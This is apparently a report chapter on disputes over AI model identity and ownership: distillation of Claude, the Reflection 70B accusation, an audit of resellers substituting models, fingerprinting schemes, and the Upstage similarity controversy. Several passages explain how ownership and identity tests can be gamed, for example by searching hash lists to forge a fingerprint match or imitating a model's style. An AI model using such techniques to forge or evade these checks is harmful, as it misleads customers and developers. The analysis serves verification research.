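Distillation was a major source of conflict between American and Chinese developers in 2026. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's countermeasures,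 including a restriction that stops users from editing the conversation history to extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October, the US government had not responded to distillation by putting any Chinese open-weight developer on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

The pressure grew in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American limits on the use of overseas data centres, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation, were delaying releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all overseas computing access.

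These losses are large, but few depend on anyone identifying a distilled model. Limits on chips and data centres affect a Chinese developer whether or not it has distilled anything. In the notation used for false alarms, p and a are equal, so the penalty does not make honesty more attractive. The limits may increase the gain from distillation, since the Reuters review presents distillation partly as a way for China to offset its restricted access to chips.

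Whether an account is blocked depends on how the customer queries the protected model, not on how the finished model writes. If resemblance to Claude became grounds for sanctions, the operator of a distilled model would have a strong reason to hide the resemblance, and a false match would do more harm to developers who had never distilled Claude.

### The Reflection 70B dispute

An unproven accusation of substitution can still do an operator lasting damage. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as the world's best open-source model. Outside evaluators struggled to reproduce its benchmark scores, and users noticed that replies from the online service sometimes identified the model as Claude. In a lecture on model forensics, Finlayson (2026) quotes a user who accused the service of running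 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and filtering the word "Claude" out of its replies.

The alleged fraud was unusual because the company would have been passing off a rival's commercial model as its own open one. This would have raised the operator's costs but given it a reputation for building a better model. The operator would have wanted an identity test to match the model it served to Reflection and not to Claude.

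Sahil Chaudhary's company, Glaive, ran the service. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reports that he first said he could not explain the references to Claude and had not managed to reproduce the scores. Nearly a month after the launch, he published the weights, training data and code with a report on what had gone wrong. He denied using Claude or filtering any words, and blamed a bug for some of the inflated scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024) lists the corrections. The score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K, but rose by about a point on MMLU.

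Many critics remained unconvinced. One pointed out that Chaudhary could have used the month to train a model that reproduced the suspicious answers. Yuchen Jin, whose company hosted Reflection at its launch, said the new figures did not support Chaudhary's account of which scores he had reproduced.

The original evidence was weak, since models often misname themselves. But the later evidence couldn't clear the operator either, because weights published in October don't show what a service ran in September. An attestation or a published commitment to the weights at launch, with proofs for the replies, could have settled the question. For an honest operator with a reputation to protect, avoiding such a dispute may be worth more than these checks cost.

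### An audit of unofficial resellers

Many sellers have no such reputation. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark results for three resellers appeared earlier, published their audit of these unofficial services, which they call "shadow APIs". Customers of these services are often in countries where the developers don't offer access. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

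One audit tested paid access to the same eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on each of three popular services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) failed verification, meaning LLMmap's best match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did.

The 11 failures are not all evidence of a cheaper substitute.

| What LLMmap matched | Endpoints | Example |
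|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B |
| Another DeepSeek model | 3 | The reasoning model matched the ordinary chat model |
| A larger or newer model from the same family | 4 | "GPT-5-mini" matched GPT-5 |

A seller trying to save money would have no obvious reason to run GPT-5 for a customer who had ordered GPT-5-mini. Some of the matches with small models are also doubtful. The "GPT-5" sold by two services matched GLM-4-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on the 2025 AIME. A model that small would be very unlikely to come that close, so these services were probably running something stronger.

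To check their methods, the researchers set up six endpoints, three honest and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. But the rate may be higher for resellers, because their software can add hidden prompts or change settings.

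Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed substitutes 18.67% of the time. It found a difference from the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons. Together, the two methods are good evidence that many customers were not getting the official service, but weaker evidence of which model each reseller ran. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown what any seller intended.

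The results cover three services between September and December 2025. The researchers chose these services for their popularity and range of models, and say the findings do not extend to the other 14. A service could also have changed models the day after the audit.

Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no clear relationship between price and loss of accuracy, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate one. One service charged more than seven times the official price for "Gemini-2.0-flash" and still failed verification. The researchers compare the situation to a "market for lemons", an economics term for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers then won't pay extra for quality, and honest sellers have trouble covering their costs.

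### Sellers with little to lose

Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services in the audit. Only one service had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper. A customer can't sue an unknown seller, and the seller can reopen under another name, so F is close to zero.

With a gain of 100, an imitation cost of 5 and no penalty, cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below 95%. Even that assumes a seller earns nothing once a test has flagged it. Many customers pay in advance, so suppose that a flagged seller keeps a share s of the gain. Cheating then pays when

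p < (G − C) / ((1 − s)G + F)

If F is zero and the seller keeps half of the gain, the right-hand side is 1.9. Since p can't exceed 1, even a perfect test would not deter the seller. Cheating is profitable whenever the seller keeps more than 5% of the gain.

A flagged operator can start again cheaply. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), one operator estimates that opening a relay, as these services are usually called in China, costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. Free software handles the billing and forwards the requests. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found median discounts of more than 94% at each of the ten cheapest relays. Customers who pay so little have less reason to spend money on testing.

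The risks for these sellers have begun to grow. On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays pass off weak models as premium ones. China Newsweek describes a Shanghai operator whom police detained for 37 days. He said that he would have to pay a fine and could not refund his customers' balances. Some of his competitors closed their own relays when they heard the news. Another operator said that suppliers now require resellers to register, and that only companies with at least 1 million yuan of registered capital can do so.

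But the police detained the Shanghai operator for obtaining access to models illegally, not for substituting them. A reseller who forwards every request to the real Claude through fraudulent accounts could be detained for the same reason. Such enforcement may encourage substitution, because a seller who secretly runs an open-weight model doesn't need fraudulent accounts. Registration is more useful to customers, since it gives them someone to hold responsible.

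Some resellers now use badges on their price lists to claim that they have passed model verification, and Zhang and colleagues found independent websites that test relays for substitution. A badge costs an anonymous seller almost nothing to display, and a seller can prepare for a public test. The independent sites can seriously hurt a seller's business if customers check them regularly and leave a service that fails, but this matters only to sellers who hope to keep their customers.

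Customers can also create a penalty in advance by requiring a deposit. In Qazi's model, the penalty is the part of the deposit that the provider forfeits plus the discounted value of the future business it loses. An anonymous reseller normally has neither at stake. If the reseller in the example kept half of its gain when flagged but forfeited a deposit of 400, cheating would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below 21%. Paying after delivery also reduces the share of the gain that a flagged seller can keep.

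## When someone wants a false match

An operator with an independent model usually gains nothing from an ownership test that links its model to Birch, a protected model. But Birch's owner could use a false match to demand licence fees from a rival or scare off the rival's customers. The owner also has an advantage over other cheats, because whoever claims ownership usually designs the test.

### Inputs that every model gets right

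Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, studied how a dishonest owner could claim someone else's image classifier. They assume that developers register their models and test images with a trusted verifier, which records the date. The verifier considers a claim only if the accused model is newer than the claimant's. A dishonest owner therefore has to register a test that will match models nobody has built yet, rather than write one to fit a rival's existing model.

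Many ownership tests report a match when two models M and M′ give similar outputs on n test inputs:

(1/n) Σᵢ dist(f(M(xᵢ)), f(M′(xᵢ))) ≤ τ

Here f summarises a model's output and τ is the threshold. The weakness is that two models can agree simply because both are right. Any competent classifier of dog breeds will label a perfect picture of a poodle correctly, with near certainty. The researchers made such pictures by shifting every pixel of an ordinary image slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error J:

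x̄ = x − γ · sign(∇J)

where γ is the size of the shift. Earlier researchers had done the opposite to attack tests that look for shared mistakes. They altered images so that many unrelated models made the same wrong guess.

The table gives the average distance from the claimant's model on three ownership tests. Smaller numbers mean more similar models. "Reused" models include fine-tuned and pruned copies, and models trained only on the original's outputs.

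| Test and images | Independent models, ordinary inputs | Independent models, easy inputs | Reused models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

The attack clearly worked against ModelDiff, where independent models ended up closer to the claimant's model than the reused ones. Against Zest, it closed most of the gap between independent and reused models. It made little difference to SAC, which wrongly matched 39.6% of independent models even without an attack. Shao and colleagues conclude that all three tests are vulnerable, but averages don't show how many innocent developers a verifier would accuse at a given threshold.

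The equivalent for a language model would be to register "What is the capital of France?" as a secret prompt and "Paris" as the secret reply. A verifier would reject that at once, but would have more trouble spotting the strongest prompt additions that Wu and colleagues tried. These look like any other fingerprint, but they also influence the replies of unrelated models.

### A signature fixed in advance

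In FIT-Print, the owner first chooses a 256-bit pattern, such as a logo reduced to a 16-by-16 grid of black and white squares. The owner then makes tiny changes to the test images until the model's outputs, converted to bits, match the logo. The verifier records the model, the images and the logo, and later counts how many bits a suspect model gets wrong. An easy image no longer helps a dishonest owner, because the verifier compares the suspect's outputs with the logo rather than with the owner's model's outputs.

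If an unrelated model's bits were coin tosses, the chance of it getting at most m of k bits wrong would be

Σ C(k, d) / 2ᵏ, summed over d from 0 to m

With 256 bits, the verifier can allow 80 errors and keep this chance below one in a billion.

Two versions of the method recognised all 48 reused models and matched none of the independent ones in 144 comparisons. This is encouraging but far from enough to confirm a false-match rate of one in a billion, since a test with a 2% rate would make no errors in 144 comparisons about 5% of the time. The formula also assumes random test images, whereas a dishonest owner chooses them. Shao and colleagues simulated an owner who optimised the images on independent models as well as its own. The independent models still made too many errors to match, but there is no proof that a better attack would fail.

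The standard version needs a model's numerical output scores, which many language model services withhold. When the image classifiers returned only a label, one version's average error rate for independent models fell from about 57% to 37%, much closer to the limit of 31.6%. For text, the researchers tried only two small, old models, GPT-2 and BERT. They measured how well these models reproduced a signature but didn't test whether someone could use the signature to make a false claim.

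### Binding questions to answers with a hash

Backdoor fingerprints, which are secret replies a model is trained to give to secret prompts, allow a simpler fraud. A dishonest owner could ask a rival's model ten unusual questions, write down the replies and claim that these had been its fingerprint all along. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this by taking the choice of replies away from the owner.

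1. The owner writes a list Q of questions, ten in the main example, and a list R of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
2. For each question qᵢ, the owner joins the question to both lists and computes a hash, Hᵢ = Hash(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R).
3. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the reply from the list.
4. The owner trains the model to give these replies and then releases it.
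5. In a dispute, the owner reveals both lists. Anyone can recompute the replies and put the questions to the suspect model.

Changing one word in any question reassigns all the replies. A given list has a negligible chance, (1/256)¹⁰, of producing ten particular replies.

However, the suspect model only has to give two of the ten expected replies for the claim to succeed. Models without the fingerprint gave the expected reply less than once in a thousand attempts, so Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of a false match at about 1 in 22,000. They keep the threshold low because a thief may disguise the stolen model. When GPT-4o paraphrased every reply from a fingerprinted model, only two of the ten fingerprints survived.

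This calculation doesn't cover a dishonest owner who exploits the low threshold by trying many lists. Suppose the owner finds 20 questions to which a rival's model gives replies from the list, such as "Sure". There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and each choice gives a fresh set of hashes. Each question has a 1 in 256 chance of being assigned the reply the rival's model already gives. About one list in 1,500 will have two or more matches by luck, and a computer can find one almost instantly. If the verifier required eight matches, the search would take around 4 × 10¹⁷ lists. A genuine fingerprint that works 90% of the time on each question would still pass 93% of the time, but the thief who paraphrases would escape.

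The hash also doesn't include a date. When two parties claim the same model, Russinovich and colleagues favour whoever can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version. Suppose a company fine-tunes Birch into a medical model, and someone else then fine-tunes the medical model. Both Birch's developer and the medical company may find their fingerprints in the result. Birch's developer can settle the matter by showing that its fingerprint was already in the medical model. This rule doesn't stop a dishonest owner from searching for lucky lists if the owner's older model also answers "Sure" to the chosen questions.

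Tsai and colleagues have the developer publish hashes of its fingerprints on a public, timestamped platform before releasing the model. The developer keeps the fingerprints secret and reveals one only in a dispute. This prevents it from searching for a matching fingerprint after a rival's model is released. The verifier also tries the fingerprint on unrelated models, which should fail, to rule out questions that every model answers alike. The verifier should also ask how many hashes the developer published, since a developer that published thousands could reveal only the one that happened to match.

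### Who would keep the register

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that some disputes need a third party that stores secrets as well as recording dates. In one version of its method, the owner keeps a small private adapter and attaches it to a suspect model to trigger the secret reply. A dishonest owner could train a new adapter that makes a rival's model give that reply. If anyone noticed that the two models' weights were very different, the owner could claim that the rival had changed them by fine-tuning. Outsiders couldn't refute this, because they had never seen the original adapter.

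A trusted registry that had held the original adapter since the model's release could use that one instead. The original should fail on an unrelated model, and an adapter made for Llama 2 did fail on GPT-J. The paper calls this kind of fraud "impossible" once both parties have registered, but supports this mainly by argument. For the version that needs no adapter, it concedes that an owner could pick a secret prompt so generic that any model might respond to it. To reject such prompts, the registry would have to judge their content as well as record when they were registered.

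A leak from the registry could help thieves work out the secret prompts. Shao and colleagues also admit that setting up a fair third party may be harder than the technical verification. They say no suitable institution exists yet and suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could take on the job.

### Framing and borrowed prestige

These papers describe fraud in experiments and thought experiments. None of them documents a real case of an owner registering a fraudulent fingerprint, a third party framing an operator, or an operator faking descent from a famous model. The scenarios that follow are hypothetical.

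A rival that wanted to frame an operator could sell it training data containing Birch's replies, presented as human writing. The operator's model would pick up some of Birch's habits and might even introduce itself as Birch. The rival could then publish the results of a style test. This would be hard to tell apart from an accident, since so much text online now comes from language models. Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Grok's replies to ChatGPT without anyone having arranged it. (The forged watermarks described earlier could frame a developer for writing a particular text, but not for copying a model.)

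An operator might also want customers to believe that its model descends from a famous one. If the famous model is open-weight, the operator has little reason to fake this, because it can download the real model and fine-tune it cheaply. If the famous model is closed, claiming descent means claiming to have its weights. The developer can deny having licensed them, and the operator would then appear to have confessed to theft. Claiming to serve the famous model itself, as the resellers in the last section did, is a more practical fraud because it requires no proof of descent.

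### Distillation without shared weights

Anyone who wants to imitate Birch needs examples of its outputs. If Birch is a closed model, collecting them for this purpose will usually breach its terms of service, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. Birch's developer can therefore complain even though the imitation contains none of Birch's weights.

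In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China. It also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers routinely apply to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

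By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
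| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

A sixth company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that trains only on purchased transcripts may never have agreed to the terms of service, so the developer might have a weaker claim against it than against the vendor.

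In February, Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the accounts and information from other companies, not by comparing their finished models with Claude. This evidence can show who collected the outputs, which a similarity score can't. But most of it is in Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

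Copying a model's style well enough to pass an identity test can take far less data. Zhang, Li and Wang trained their LLMmap impersonators on about 640 prompts. Collecting replies to so few prompts from a closed model could breach the same terms, but it would lack the hallmarks of distillation that Anthropic describes, such as massive volume and highly repetitive prompts.

### When the service really is Claude

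The September report also describes services that would have matched Claude because Claude was writing the replies. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned the replies under the name of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code.

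An identity test on one of those requests should have matched Claude, and the match would have been correct. But someone who mistook it for the result of an ownership test might have concluded that Moonshot had built Kimi from stolen Claude weights, even though the service's replies would have been no evidence about Kimi's weights. A tester could also have missed the forwarding, because DeepSeek looked for text in each request that identified the coding tool, and plain test prompts might have gone to DeepSeek's own model.

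These companies had no obvious wish to be matched with Claude. If Anthropic's account is right, they accepted the risk because the forwarded requests gave them training data.

### Could a copier plead imitation?

A match can have several explanations, and its value as evidence depends on how often each explanation produces a match. Suppose a developer tests 100 suspect models, of which 10 are derived from Birch, 30 are distilled from it and 60 are unrelated. The rates below are invented for illustration.

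| | Style test: share matched | Style test: models matched | Secret prompts: share matched | Secret prompts: models matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 derived models | 90% | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 distilled models | 60% | 18 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 60 unrelated models | 3% | 1.8 | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Share of matches that are derived | | 31% | | 96% |

More than two thirds of the models that the style test matches to Birch have none of Birch's weights. The test rarely matches unrelated models, so a study that left out distillation would make it look reliable. A thief who faced only this evidence could plausibly say that the model had merely learned to write like Birch, and the success of Zhang, Li and Wang's impersonators would support that argument.

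The plea is much weaker against secret prompts. A distilled model would have to learn the secret replies from Birch's outputs, and those replies seldom appear in ordinary text. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports that the secret reply appeared in only one sentence when four fingerprinted models generated 2,000 sentences each.

A FIT-Print match, however, can't show whether someone took a model's weights or only trained a new model on its outputs. FIT-Print matched all eight of the image classifiers that Shao and colleagues had made by the second method, called extraction. They consider this a success because they count extraction as a form of reuse.

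If Birch is closed, an operator who claims to have imitated it may be admitting to a breach of contract. The operator can also be asked for proof. Someone who really trained a separate model should have its weights, training logs and intermediate versions, as well as the outputs collected from Birch, all of which a thief would have to invent. The makers of Llama3-V could hardly have used this defence once OpenBMB had shown that Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code after a change of names.

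### Upstage and the 96.8% match

The South Korean company Upstage had to produce such records at the start of 2026. It was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. He had compared some of the two models' weights and found a similarity of 96.8%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

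Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day, streamed it live and disclosed its training records. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that these particular weights would look alike in any two models. He compared the accusation to pointing out that two English dictionaries have similar contents. According to Digital Today, he also denied that the company had manipulated a software licence. He said it had reused openly licensed code to make the model easier to run and had since corrected the attribution.

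Ko apologised on 3 January, saying he had gone public before cross-checking because the model was a matter of national interest. His company, Sionic AI, then published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which shows what went wrong.

The weights in question come from LayerNorm, the part of a model that rescales numbers as they pass between layers. Ko had measured their cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

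cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and often cluster around a common value, so their cosine similarity is high for almost any pair of models. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first and gives −1.

Sionic AI applied both measures to four pairs of models. The figures are for the layer in each pair with the highest cosine similarity.

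| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned descendant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By either measure, Solar Open resembles GLM no more than Microsoft's Phi does. Like Shao's easy images, Ko's original comparison was flawed because unrelated models also pass it. There is no sign he chose it dishonestly, but comparing one more unrelated model would have exposed the problem before he accused anyone.

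The new analysis removed the basis for the accusation but did not prove that Upstage trained the model from scratch. LayerNorm accounts for less than 0.0002% of the model's weights, and Sionic AI recommends broader methods such as REEF. Upstage's training records are stronger evidence for its side. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, notes that the dispute also left a debate about how to scrutinise national AI projects.

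Another team in the project, led by Naver Cloud, faced a claim that the correlation test would not have ruled out. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the image-processing part of Naver's model closely matched the same part of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The cosine similarity was above 99.5% and the correlation above 98.9%, close to what Sionic AI found between GLM and its real descendant.
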